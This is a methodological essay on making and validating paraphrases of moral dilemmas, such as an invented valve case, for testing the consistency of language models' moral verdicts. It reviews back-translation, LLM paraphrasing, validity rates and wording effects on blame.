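A person who rewrites a vignette from scratch can change the sentence structure that a template holds fixed. Here is an invented rewrite of Mara's case:

> One worker will die if Mara turns a valve, and four will die if she does not. Toxic fumes are drifting towards the room with the four, and the valve sends the fumes into the room with the one. She turns it. Was this permissible?

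The template above could not have produced this text with any combination of fillers. But the writer has to check every sentence of each rewrite against the feature list, so handmade sets tend to be small.

Madur wrote ten pairs of scenarios to compare reasoning modes. No independent panel validated them, and the paper reports no separate check that the two versions in each pair match. Madur justifies this by arguing that the analysis depends only on whether verdicts agree, not on which verdict is correct. That argument works when different models judge the same text, but not for paraphrases, because two versions can differ in moral content whether or not anyone knows the correct verdict.

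With the reasoning mode off, only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash flipped, once each. Madur also lists the scenarios on which the five models disagreed. The list includes only one form of a case about a friend's fraud and only one form of a transplant case, so one flip must have occurred in each pair. The other four models gave the same verdict on both forms of each case. This is mild evidence against serious drift, though models can miss drift too. Settling the matter would require a line-by-line comparison of the two forms, preferably by someone other than the writer, who already knows what each sentence is supposed to mean.

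### Fillers that carry moral information

The main danger in both methods is that the researcher wrongly assumes a detail is neutral. Madur's benchmark also contains sets of three texts that vary the people's background to test whether the verdict changes. In one set, a parent steals from a supermarket. With the reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.1 excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. Madur presents this as a typical example of variation by demographic group. But the three parents differ in need as well as class, and need is a traditional excuse for theft, so the model may have responded to the children's hunger.

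Job titles would cause similar trouble in Mara's case. If "workers" becomes "engineers", a reader may wonder whether the four caused the leak. If "Mara" becomes "Mara, the safety officer", she acquires a duty to protect everyone in the building. Even "employees" might suggest that the firm owes these people something. A place can matter too, since "a room in a prison" may suggest that the people inside have done something wrong.

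Changing a name, such as "Mara" to "Nora", is harder to judge because a name can indicate a person's sex, religion or ethnic background. Most people would say that none of this should affect the verdict. If so, a flip would reveal a bias that the researcher wants to know about. She should still report it separately, because reacting to a person's apparent background is a different fault from reacting to the choice between "drifting" and "moving".

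Researchers handle such details differently. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), the instructions for generating dilemmas specify a neutral tone and generic names and places, without specific cultural or geographical references. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead changed them deliberately, using a prompt that lists decor, weather, time of day and minor hobbies as examples of morally irrelevant details. These are reasonable guesses for most stories, but any of them can matter in a particular one. Leaving a friend at the roadside, for example, is worse in a snowstorm than on a summer afternoon. Researchers therefore need to recheck a list of neutral details before using it for a new vignette.

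## Paraphrases made by back-translation and by language models

Templates repeat the same few sentences, and rewriting thousands of vignettes by hand takes too long, so researchers who need many varied paraphrases use software. The older method is to translate a text into another language and back, and the newer one is to ask a language model for a paraphrase. Both can restructure whole sentences, but they can also change any feature on the list, whereas a template confines changes to its slots.

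### Translating into another language and back

Suppose one translator translates Mara's case into German, and another, who has never seen the English text, translates the German back into English. The result will usually tell the same story in somewhat different words. Researchers call this method back-translation or round-trip translation, and the language in the middle the pivot.

Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005), in *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, turned the idea into a formula for short phrases. They used the proceedings of the European Parliament in English and German, and matched English phrases to their German counterparts. In one sentence "under control" matches "unter Kontrolle", and in another the same German phrase matches "in check". That makes "in check" a candidate paraphrase of "under control", with the probability

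p(e₂|e₁) = Σ_f p(f|e₁) p(e₂|f).

Here e₁ is the original phrase, e₂ is the candidate, and f is any German phrase that links them. For each f, the formula multiplies the probability that e₁ translates as f by the probability that f translates back as e₂, then adds up the products. Both probabilities come from counting matches in the corpus. The best paraphrase is the candidate, other than e₁, with the highest total.

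Bannard and Callison-Burch tested paraphrasing through a pivot language on 46 phrases. They put the top-ranked paraphrases into real sentences, and two native speakers judged whether each sentence kept its meaning. The meaning was preserved in 84.7% of the sentences when people had corrected the matching of phrases between languages by hand, and in 64.5% when software had done all the matching. Adding French, Spanish and Italian pivots barely improved the results. Even with hand-corrected matching, the candidate paraphrases for "crystal clear" included "very unclear".

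Later researchers used neural translation systems, which handle whole sentences. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, made over 50 million pairs of English sentences by translating in only one direction, from Czech to English. They machine-translated Czech sentences that already had English translations, many of them film subtitles, and paired the two English versions. They also scored each pair's similarity automatically, and two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five score bands. In the top band, 86 of the 100 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details. In the bottom band only two did, yet 94 of the machine translations had no grammatical errors. Checking such paraphrases only for awkward English will therefore miss most of those that change the meaning.

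One of Wieting and Gimpel's example pairs would fail a check against any list of features that a paraphrase must preserve. In the reference translation, a speaker has "taken out tons and tons of guys", which presumably means that he killed them. In the machine translation, he has "done it to dozens of men". The number is smaller, and the killing is called only "it".

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used paraphrases to find faults in models, much as a paraphrase test of moral judgment does. They generated the paraphrases by back-translation through Portuguese and French and looked for those that changed a model's correct answer to a wrong one. From these they derived general rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's", and asked experts which rules preserved meaning. The experts accepted an average of 17.32 of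 20 rules for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, but only 8.69 of 20 for a model that answered questions about pictures.

One rule the experts accepted for film reviews replaced "is" with "was" and reversed 4% of the model's correct answers. They had good reason to accept it, because "It was a really good show" is as favourable as "It is a really good show". The same rule would be risky in a moral vignette, where the past tense can give readers hindsight. The pivot languages, Portuguese and French, both mark tense, so this change probably came from loose translation.

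No published study of moral vignettes seems to have made its paraphrases by back-translation, so the evidence on the method's reliability comes from other kinds of text. The method is still in use. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) translated models' replies into Japanese and back to change their style while keeping the content fixed. It used Japanese because earlier work had found that pivot languages unrelated to English give more varied paraphrases.

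### Distinctions that a pivot can lose

The assumption that the content stays fixed has a known weakness. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, rewrote the pivot formula for whole sentences with Bayes' rule. For an original sentence x_s, a paraphrase x_p and possible translations y, it becomes

P(x_p|x_s) = P(x_p) Σ_y P(y|x_s) P(y|x_p) / P(y).

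The sum measures how much the two sentences' translations overlap. A single shared translation can make it large, even if all their other translations differ. For example, the Spanish sentence "Irá a la escuela" can mean "He will go to school" or "She will go to school", so a round trip through Spanish can turn one into the other.

The same thing can happen to "She turns the valve". Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a system translates it as "Gira la válvula" 80% of the time and as "Ella gira la válvula" 20% of the time. "Ella" means "she", so the longer version always comes back as "She turns the valve". The shorter one comes back as "He turns the valve" with probability 0.5, as "She turns the valve" with probability 0.3 and as the command "Turn the valve" with probability 0.2. By the pivot formula, "He turns the valve" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the command has 0.8 ×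 0.2 = 0.16. The original sentence doesn't count as a paraphrase of itself, so the most probable paraphrase is "He turns the valve". Readers who have just learned that Mara can turn a valve will now think that some unnamed man turned it.

Other distinctions are at risk in the same way. The examples in this table are invented, but each relies on a real feature of the pivot language:

| Distinction | Original | Possible result | Why the pivot allows it | What changes in Mara's case |
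|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | "She turns the valve" | "She turned the valve" | Chinese verbs have no tense endings | Readers may judge with hindsight |
| Modality | "Mara can turn a valve" | "Mara may turn a valve" | Spanish "puede" covers both | An ability can look like a permission |
| Number | "the worker" | "the workers" | Japanese nouns are usually the same in singular and plural | Number harmed |
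| Voice | "She turns the valve" | "The valve is turned" | Japanese often omits the subject | The person who acts disappears |

The change of modality is especially awkward because "Mara may turn a valve" seems to answer the question readers are asked about the vignette. Missing noun endings are a familiar problem in software testing. *SemMT* (2020), which describes a method for finding translation errors through round-trip translation, warns that they make the results depend on the choice of languages. Mara's case is partly protected because it states the numbers four and one, but a vignette that refers only to "the worker" and "the workers" would not be.

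Context can prevent some of these errors. A system that translates the whole vignette at once can use the name "Mara" to work out who "she" is. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* translated each sentence independently, without this context. Even with context, a round trip can confuse the people in a story. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 short items for round-trip translation by language models, includes sentences about two similar people in which the events survive but it is no longer clear who did what. These sentences best distinguished the tested models. They matter here because almost every moral dilemma involves at least two people whose roles must not change, and Mara's also has two rooms that could be confused. The benchmark also covers hedging and irony, which matter when a vignette says that something "might" happen or reports what someone said in jest.

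The other factor in the rewritten formula, P(x_p), is the general probability of the paraphrase as an English sentence. It favours ordinary sentences over unusual ones. This is harmless if "moving" replaces "drifting", but the unusual detail in a moral dilemma is often what makes the dilemma hard. A story in which a rescuer abandons a drowning child to save a dog could easily become one in which she saves the child.

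Ormazabal and colleagues proposed counting two sentences as paraphrases only if they have all the same translations, with the same probabilities. "She turns the valve" and "He turns the valve" would then fail, because only the first can become "Ella gira la válvula". Exact matches are practically impossible, so the researchers trained a system that approximates the condition, and it did better than round-trip translation in their experiments. The system still relies on translation to measure meaning, so it would miss any distinction that the pivot language never expresses.

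### Asking a language model for a paraphrase

A language model can paraphrase a vignette directly in English, without a pivot language. It can process the whole vignette at once and follow instructions about what to keep. Bonagiri and colleagues used this method for their Moral Consistency Corpus in 2024, with models that are now obsolete. They took 10,000 questions from an existing collection of moral exchanges between people and chatbots, and had Vicuna-13b, a small open model, write five paraphrases of each. The prompt contained one worked example and the instruction "Do not change the meaning of the text and be concise". They kept the paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic metric that rewards similar meaning in different words.

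Shortening a vignette can remove a morally relevant feature, because a concise writer might consider a clause like "and will kill them" obvious and leave it out. Shortening does little damage to a one-line question.

For 500 questions in the corpus, human raters compared the models' answers in pairs and decided whether they meant the same. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the measurement of how far the answers differed, but it doesn't show whether the questions were equivalent. Bonagiri and colleagues looked over Vicuna's output before choosing the model, though they warn that the paraphrases were "not fully monitored by the authors or any humans", and apparently nobody rated them systematically.

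That gap affects how to read one of Bonagiri and colleagues' main results. When they asked a model the same question five times, its answers became less consistent as they raised the temperature. When they gave it five paraphrases instead, consistency was low even at the lowest temperature and hardly changed. They conclude that inconsistency is an intrinsic property of the models. But paraphrases that differ in meaning would produce the same pattern, because a model that answers different questions differently will do so at any temperature. The experiment shows that randomness was not the main cause of the inconsistency. It doesn't show how much of the rest came from changes in wording and how much from changes in meaning.

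### How often the paraphrases are valid

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, did check their paraphrases. They took short descriptions of everyday situations from a social bias benchmark and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five kinds of edit, such as changing only the prepositions or turning active sentences into passive ones. Two people rated each of the 4,452 paraphrases, and a third broke ties. A paraphrase counted as valid if it followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning.

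The first two columns of figures below give the share of valid paraphrases. The last two give the share that failed because the meaning had changed, calculated from the error rates that Chataigner and colleagues report:

| Type of edit | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Meaning changed, GPT-4o | Meaning changed, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
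| Active or passive voice | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |
| Formal style | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

Most of the failures behind the low figures for voice may not matter in a paraphrase test. In 57% of GPT-4o's failures and 67% of DeepSeek's, the model had not followed the instruction. For example, it had restructured the sentence without changing the voice, or had replaced words that it should have left alone. If such a text keeps the meaning, a researcher can still use it as a paraphrase, but she can't report the result as an effect of the passive voice, which matters if she is studying how voice affects blame.

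The percentages for changed meaning could be too low, because each invalid paraphrase received only one label. A paraphrase that both broke the instruction and changed the meaning may have been counted only as breaking the instruction. On the other hand, not every change of meaning is morally relevant. DeepSeek wrote that a family needed "a novel lodger" instead of a new roommate, which is silly but doesn't affect anyone's guilt.

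Other changes would matter a great deal in a moral vignette. In one paraphrase, two people who had "missed a lot of work" became people who had "avoided" it. People can miss work because they are ill, but avoiding it is deliberate. One annotator rejected this paraphrase and another accepted it. The annotators agreed poorly on synonyms, so the figures in that row are less certain than the others. GPT-4o also rewrote a sentence about a slow day at a crisis centre, when only two people came in, to say that their arrival was "making it" a slow day. This turned a description into a causal claim. A similar change to Mara's case could turn a side effect into a means.

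The instructions may have encouraged some of these errors. The prompt illustrated synonyms with Bhagat and Hovy's change from "slim" to "skinny", even though it also required the meaning to stay the same. Its example of formal style changed "my lil guy" to "my companion". A model that imitates these examples will learn that it can change connotations and relationships.

There seem to be no comparable validity rates for the leading models of 2026. Their rates are probably higher than GPT-4o's because they follow instructions better, but this is a guess. DeepSeek-V3.1 came out more than a year after GPT-4o but produced a smaller share of valid paraphrases for three of the five edits. None of these figures comes from moral vignettes. A researcher who uses a new model therefore has to measure its validity rate on her own texts.

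She can also give the model more help than a general instruction to keep the meaning. An invented prompt for Mara's case might read:

> Rewrite the case below. You may change the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the order of the facts. Keep these facts exactly: Mara acts by turning the valve; four people will certainly die if she does not; one person will certainly die if she does; that death is a side effect of moving the fumes. Do not say whether Mara knows about the one worker, whether anyone consented, or how she is related to the people at risk. Do not describe anyone as good, bad, brave or careless. Keep the final question word for word.

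The prompt contains a feature list that specifies what must stay fixed and which gaps to leave open. The model may not follow the list, so the researcher still has to compare each result with it, but the same standard is used to write the paraphrases and to check them.

### Refusals and violent dilemmas

Models sometimes refuse to write a paraphrase. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of every question in a sample from six general benchmarks. It refused for 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language or content. That is about 0.06%, although the study gives the share as less than 0.0004%, and its counts for the separate benchmarks add up to only 13 refusals. Refusals were very rare by any of these counts, and Lunardi and colleagues left the affected questions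 out.

Their questions covered school science, common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects. Moral dilemmas contain far more killing, torture, abuse and suicide, so the refusal rate could be much higher, but nobody seems to have measured it. Chataigner and colleagues expect refusals when a model is asked to rephrase hateful language. A model would probably paraphrase Mara's case, because it resembles a workplace accident, but it might refuse a dilemma in which a parent smothers a crying baby to save a hidden group of refugees.

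Leaving out dilemmas that the paraphrasing model refuses to rewrite can also distort the flip rate. Suppose a set has 80 mild dilemmas with a flip rate of 10% and 20 violent ones with a flip rate of 30%. The overall rate is 14%. If the paraphrasing model refuses all the violent dilemmas, the researcher measures 10% and doesn't learn that the model she is testing is less consistent on violent dilemmas. She should therefore report how many dilemmas the paraphrasing model refused, and rewrite those by hand.

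A model might soften a violent dilemma instead of refusing to paraphrase it, so that "smothers the baby" becomes "silences the baby" and "will kill them" becomes "will put them in danger". This is harder to notice than a refusal because the researcher still gets a complete set of paraphrases, but the violent dilemmas in it have systematically lower stakes. Researchers therefore need to read paraphrases of violent vignettes more closely than those of mild ones, even if the model never refuses.

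### Variety against fidelity

A paraphrase has to differ from the original to test anything, but the more it differs, the more chances it has to lose a feature that the original had. In Wieting and Gimpel's data, 86% of the pairs in the top score band had the same meaning, and the two sentences in a pair shared on average 35% of their three-word sequences. In the band below, they shared 17%, and only 56% of the pairs had the same meaning. The lower overlap may not explain the whole drop, because the lower bands also contained wrongly matched sentences. Still, a researcher who asks for more varied paraphrases can't assume that they will be as valid.

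Ormazabal and colleagues' system has a setting, λ, that determines how strongly training rewards keeping the information needed for translation, compared with discarding the original wording. They chose 0.73 because it worked best in preliminary tests on ordinary text. For moral vignettes it would make sense to favour fidelity more heavily, because one lost word can invalidate a paraphrase even if the rest is worded in a new way.

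Automatic paraphrases can also be less varied than they look. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their back-translated sentences with ones that people had written to fool the same models. For film reviews, the automatic versions differed from the original by 9.0 characters on average, and the human ones by 43.3. Language models rewrite more freely but tend to repeat certain kinds of edit. When Chataigner and colleagues asked for paraphrases without specifying the kind of edit, the results were mostly synonym substitutions and formal rewrites, with few changes of voice and very few changes of preposition. These proportions are approximate because the software used to classify the edits was imperfect. If they are broadly right, five paraphrases from an open-ended prompt may all make the same kind of edit.

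Specifying the edits also lets researchers measure the effect of each kind separately. On the bias benchmark, the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3-8B, hardly changed when Chataigner and colleagues averaged over all five kinds of edit, but it rose by 1.9% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. A moral flip rate can also hide opposite effects like these.

The most practical way to get both variety and fidelity is to generate more paraphrases than necessary and keep the good ones. Only 39% of DeepSeek's voice changes were valid, but it generated five candidates per text, and 76% of the texts had at least one valid candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues let people choose from the five candidates that their software ranked highest. For questions about pictures, this raised the share of cases with an equivalent paraphrase that changed the model's answer from 36% to 45%. They selected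 paraphrases that changed the answer because they were looking for faults, but the selection must not depend on the verdict when the aim is to estimate a flip rate, because it discards the paraphrases that left the verdict unchanged.

### Repeated rewriting

One tempting way to get more variety is to paraphrase the paraphrase. Here is an invented chain that starts from a clause in Mara's case:

1. The fumes "will kill them".
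2. The fumes "are deadly to anyone inside".
3. The fumes "are a deadly danger to the people inside".
4. The fumes "are a danger to the people inside".

Each version is a fairly reasonable paraphrase of the one before it, but the last no longer says that anyone will die. Each rewriter sees only the previous version, so once one of them drops the certainty of death, the next has no reason to restore it.

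Small error rates add up quickly in such a chain. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping every feature, and later rewrites never repair earlier damage, the tenth version has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of still being valid. Ten paraphrases written directly from the base vignette would each have a 95% chance. The errors may also accumulate in one direction. If a model tends to produce common phrases and familiar stories, each rewrite can move the vignette further toward them. Mara's four workers might become five, for example, because five is the usual number in the trolley problem.

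*Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (2021) describes a system that rewrites a sentence over several rounds to get further from the original wording. To limit drift, its designers trained a second model to reconstruct the original from the result of every round, and penalised the system when the reconstruction failed. They assumed that if the original could be reconstructed from a paraphrase, the paraphrase had kept its meaning. This is a sensible safeguard, but it can fail when the second model guesses missing content correctly. If most vignettes in the training data involve certain death, the second model may reconstruct "will kill them" from "are a danger to them", although the paraphrase no longer contains that fact. The safeguard also reduced variety, because without genuine paraphrases in its training data, the second model tended to push the system towards copying the sentence.

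For a moral paraphrase set, the researcher loses little by avoiding chains. She can request each paraphrase directly from the base vignette, asking for a different kind of edit each time. If she does use a chain, she has to compare every version with the original feature list, not the previous version.

### One model in several roles

Language models can do up to three tasks in a paraphrase test: writing the paraphrases, judging whether they are equivalent, and giving moral verdicts on them. Using one model for all three saves money, but the model may repeat its mistakes. If it treats "will kill" and "could kill" as interchangeable when writing, it will probably do the same when judging, and so approve a paraphrase that changes the meaning. A different model is more likely to catch such errors, though it may share some of the same weaknesses because many models are trained on similar texts.

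Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write the new questions and also included it among the 34 models that answered them. It was one of the most consistent. That may reflect real ability, because several models that wrote none of the questions were just as consistent. But a model may also process its own phrasing more easily, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by not including GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 among the nine models they tested.

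Lunardi and colleagues also inferred the quality of the paraphrases from the models' answers. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six versions of a question (the original and its five paraphrases) in about 70% to 85% of cases. The number of different answers grew steadily with each added paraphrase, regardless of order. The models were also equally accurate on the first and the fifth paraphrase. Lunardi and colleagues took these results as support for semantic equivalence.

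These results cannot establish that the paraphrases were valid. The number of different answers can't fall as questions are added, so it would also rise if every paraphrase contained an error. Equal accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases suggests that they were of similar quality, but that quality could have been poor. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation and plan manual checks. In their benchmarks, a drop in accuracy can at least prompt someone to look for a faulty question. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so their paraphrases have to be checked by comparing the texts themselves.

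## How paraphrases change stakes and agency

Comparing two versions of a dilemma is easier if the researcher first draws a grid of who lives and who dies under each option. For Mara's case it looks like this:

| | Four workers | One worker |
|---|---|---|
| Mara turns the valve | Live (implied) | Dies (explicit) |
| Mara does nothing | Die (explicit) | Lives (implied) |

The base vignette makes explicit only who dies under each choice. Readers infer that the four survive if the fumes go elsewhere and that the one worker survives if Mara does nothing. A paraphrase can change an entry in this grid, leave one out or swap the rows. It can also keep every entry but make explicit who survives instead of who dies, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

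### Certainty, numbers and missing people

When "will kill them" became "could kill them", Mara had less reason to turn the valve. A similar edit to the other death gives her more reason:

> Toxic fumes are drifting towards a room with four workers and will kill them. Mara can turn a valve that sends the fumes into another room, where one worker may die. She turns the valve. Was this permissible?

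Suppose a woman turns a valve to save four people, knowing that one worker will die. If a paraphrase makes only that worker's death uncertain, a judge who condemned her in the original could consistently approve. Making all the deaths uncertain can also change the verdict, even though the ratio stays the same. If everyone at risk dies with probability p, doing nothing leads to 4p deaths on average and turning the valve leads to p. But someone who rejects killing one person to save four may still accept exposing one person to a small risk to spare four people the same risk.

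People respond to certainty itself as well as to the average number of deaths. The best-known evidence comes from a problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reprints its full wording. Participants choose between two programs for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Both programs save 200 people on average, but 72% of the group chose A.

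When McDonald and colleagues collected framing experiments, they required both versions of a scenario to have the same expected value (average outcome). That requirement would be too weak for paraphrases, because programs A and B also meet it. A stricter check is to ask how many out of 100 such accidents would kill each person in the story under each choice. In the base vignette, all 100 would kill each of the four if Mara does nothing, and all 100 would kill the one if she turns the valve. The paraphrase that uses "may die" fails this check because it gives no figure.

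Vague numbers cause a similar problem. Programs A and B save the same number of people on average only because 200 is a third of 600. If A saved "some people", every reader would have to guess which program was better. Vagueness affects Mara's case less, since "several workers" still outnumber one, but a judge who permits killing one person only to save many more needs to know whether "several" means three or ten. The researcher also has to check that each number stays with its group. If a paraphrase has the fumes heading for one worker and the valve sending them towards four, it still contains both numbers, but almost anyone would find Mara's choice indefensible.

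A paraphrase can make the harm less severe without any obvious softening. "Four casualties" may include people with minor injuries, and workers "overcome" by fumes may only have fainted. The simplest safeguard is to require a plain word for death wherever the base vignette has one.

A summary can damage the grid even if every statement in it is true. Here are two invented summaries of Mara's case:

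> Mara turns a valve to steer toxic fumes away from four workers. Was this permissible?

> Mara turns a valve that sends toxic fumes into a room where one worker will die. Was this permissible?

One summary omits the victim, and the other omits the four people she saves. A sensible model will answer "permissible" to the first and "not permissible" to the second, so one of the summaries will produce a flip whatever the model's verdict on the base vignette.

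A paraphrase can just as easily remove alternatives. If Mara "has to" turn the valve, readers may conclude that she had no choice, and few people blame someone for what she could not avoid. The researcher can catch all these omissions by filling in the grid from the paraphrase alone, without looking at the base vignette. If an entry stays empty or an option is missing, the paraphrase is faulty.

### Lives saved and lives lost

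Tversky and Kahneman gave a second group the same two programs in different words. With program C, 400 people would die. With program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 people would. C is the same as A, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and D is the same as B. But only 22% favoured C, compared with 72% for A.

Tversky and Kahneman considered this a failure of rationality, because a preference between two options should not reverse when only the description changes. Critics doubt that the two descriptions give readers the same information. McDonald and colleagues cite contributions to this debate by Mandel and by Sher and McKenzie.

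One reason for doubt is that people often read a bare number as a minimum. Suppose participants take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and guess 250. Program A is then better than program B, which saves 200 on average. If they also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and guess 450, program C is worse than program D, under which 400 people die on average. Someone who reads the numbers this way can consistently prefer A in one wording and D in the other. The instructions described the figures as an exact scientific estimate, which should discourage this reading, but participants may not have applied that phrase to every number.

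Word choice can also be evidence. If a safety inspector reports that Mara "killed a worker" when he could have written that she "saved four", he reveals something about his view of her decision. A reader who trusts safety inspectors may reasonably take that view into account.

The researcher can largely remove the doubt about numbers by specifying in both wordings how many people will live and die under each option, as in "If Mara turns the valve, exactly four workers will live and exactly one will die. If she does nothing, exactly one will live and exactly four will die." The researcher can't remove the hint that a choice of words may carry, so flips between "saved" and "killed" wordings belong in a separate row of the results, with flips from other disputed changes.

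An experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, comes closer to Mara's case. Participants resolved dilemmas in which one of two groups of people would die. Half read the problems in terms of killing and half in terms of saving, and the wording strongly influenced their answers even though the outcomes were identical. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) describes the result for one of these dilemmas, the trolley problem. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the text described it as saving the five than as killing the one, although they all knew that five would live and one would die. In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of the dilemmas, which affected answers in one series of problems but had no major effect in two others.

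However, "kill" may change the meaning as well as the emphasis. In the base vignette, one worker "will die". "Mara kills one worker" adds the claim that Mara is the killer, rather than the fumes or whoever caused the leak. Many readers would have inferred this from the base vignette, but for the rest it is new information.

In published research, positive or negative wording has at most a moderate effect on moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people read each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If half of people approved of an act in one wording, an effect of 0.50 would mean that roughly 69% approved in the other, and an effect of 0.22 would mean that roughly 59% did. The reversal in the disease problem is much larger, so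 it is a poor guide to how people will react to a typical rewording.

A difference between groups also doesn't determine how many individuals would change their minds. Demaree-Cotton subtracted the gap between the groups from 100% for each framing effect she reviewed, and concluded that on average 80% of people would have given the same judgment in either frame. McDonald and colleagues reject this method. It can mislead in cases like the disease problem, where the gap is 50 points. If everyone who would choose C would also choose A, 50% of people change their preference. But if nobody would choose both, 72% change in one direction and 22% in the other, a total of 94%. With a language model, the researcher can run both wordings many times on the same model and observe the reversals directly.

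### Who turned the valve

A paraphrase can remove Mara from her own act by degrees:

- "The valve is turned by Mara." She is still the agent.
- "The valve is turned." Somebody turned it, but not necessarily her.
- "The valve turns." It may have turned by itself.

Changing a sentence to the passive loses no facts if the paraphrase keeps "by Mara", but omitting her name leaves readers to infer who acted. They may still guess that she turned the valve, since they know that she can. However, "The valve turns" could equally describe an automatic device, and then "Was this permissible?" has no human act to refer to.

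Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, measured how much this kind of wording affects blame. They gave 236 students an account of an accidental restaurant fire. In the agentive version, Mrs Smith flops her napkin on a candle, topples the candle and ignites the tablecloth. In the non-agentive version, the napkin flops, the candle topples and the tablecloth ignites. Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Readers of the agentive version blamed her more (an average of 4.83 versus 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 versus $689).

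In a second study, 179 students read one of the two accounts and learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. Those who read the agentive account still charged her $153 more on average. This effect was over a quarter as large as the effect of learning that the panel had assigned her a lot of blame rather than a little.

The two accounts are not strictly equivalent, so these results may not be a reaction to wording alone. If Mrs Smith toppled the candle, then the candle toppled, but a candle can also topple because somebody else bumps the table. Readers of the agentive account therefore had better evidence that she caused the damage. Fausey and Boroditsky wondered whether the two groups had imagined different events.

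They tested this with an event that people could see for themselves, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which part of Janet Jackson's costume came off as Justin Timberlake reached across her. Of 589 participants, some only read about it, and others also watched a six-second video before or after reading. Those who read that Timberlake "tore" the costume assigned him 39% of the blame on average, compared with 30% among those who read that the costume "tore". Those who read the "Timberlake tore" version also wanted him to pay 53% more in fines. Watching the video did not reliably weaken the effect of the wording, which suggests that the effect wasn't only due to readers lacking information about the event. But such a short clip may not show whether he tore the costume or it came apart as he held it.

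Tonković and colleagues (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies in English and Croatian. The effect replicated in English, but the Croatian results were mixed, according to *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications. A researcher who tests models in several languages therefore can't assume that this edit has the same effect in each.

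Records of real trials show a similar pattern. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. When the charge was killing, 65% of cases with the word "killed" in the record ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 56% of cases with "died". They caution that people may have chosen the more agentive "killed" when the defendant was more clearly guilty.

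Fausey and Boroditsky compared "she toppled the candle" with "the candle toppled", not with "the candle was toppled", so none of this measures the effect of the passive voice. The closest evidence comes from Zhou, Smith and Lee's *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, which analysed over 22,000 posts from a forum whose users decide whether the author of a story is in the wrong. Posts that received different verdicts differed significantly in their use of the first-person passive, as in "I was told". But people who have behaved badly may describe events differently, so the grammar may not have influenced the verdict.

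Language models also handle this edit badly. When Chataigner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for voice changes, it altered the meaning about a fifth of the time. To check a paraphrase of Mara's case, the researcher can find each verb that leads to a death and confirm, from the paraphrase alone, that Mara is its agent.

### From killing to letting die

"Mara lets one worker die" keeps her in the story but changes what she does. It poorly describes the base vignette, where the worker dies because she turns the valve. A paraphrase can also change the story to fit "lets", as in the earlier version where Mara leaves the automatic valve alone. This swaps the rows of the grid, so four people die if Mara acts and one dies if she does nothing.

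For many people, this edit changes a morally relevant feature. Demaree-Cotton tabulates results from Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who asked whether saving people by actively killing one person is worse than saving them by allowing one person to die. Between 44% and 59% agreed in every group, from people outside academia to philosophers, including 56% of ethicists with a doctorate. The judgment can also depend on the order in which people read the cases. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), 80% of participants who read about the omission first rated the act as worse than the corresponding omission, compared with 50% of those who read about the act first.

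The edit also reverses the effect of any general preference for doing nothing. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020) points out that in a typical dilemma about sacrificing one person for several, the consequences favour acting, while a bias towards inaction and, usually, moral norms oppose it. In the version with the automatic valve, doing nothing has the better outcome. A judge with a strong preference for inaction might therefore condemn Mara in the base vignette and approve of her here without considering the difference between killing and letting die.

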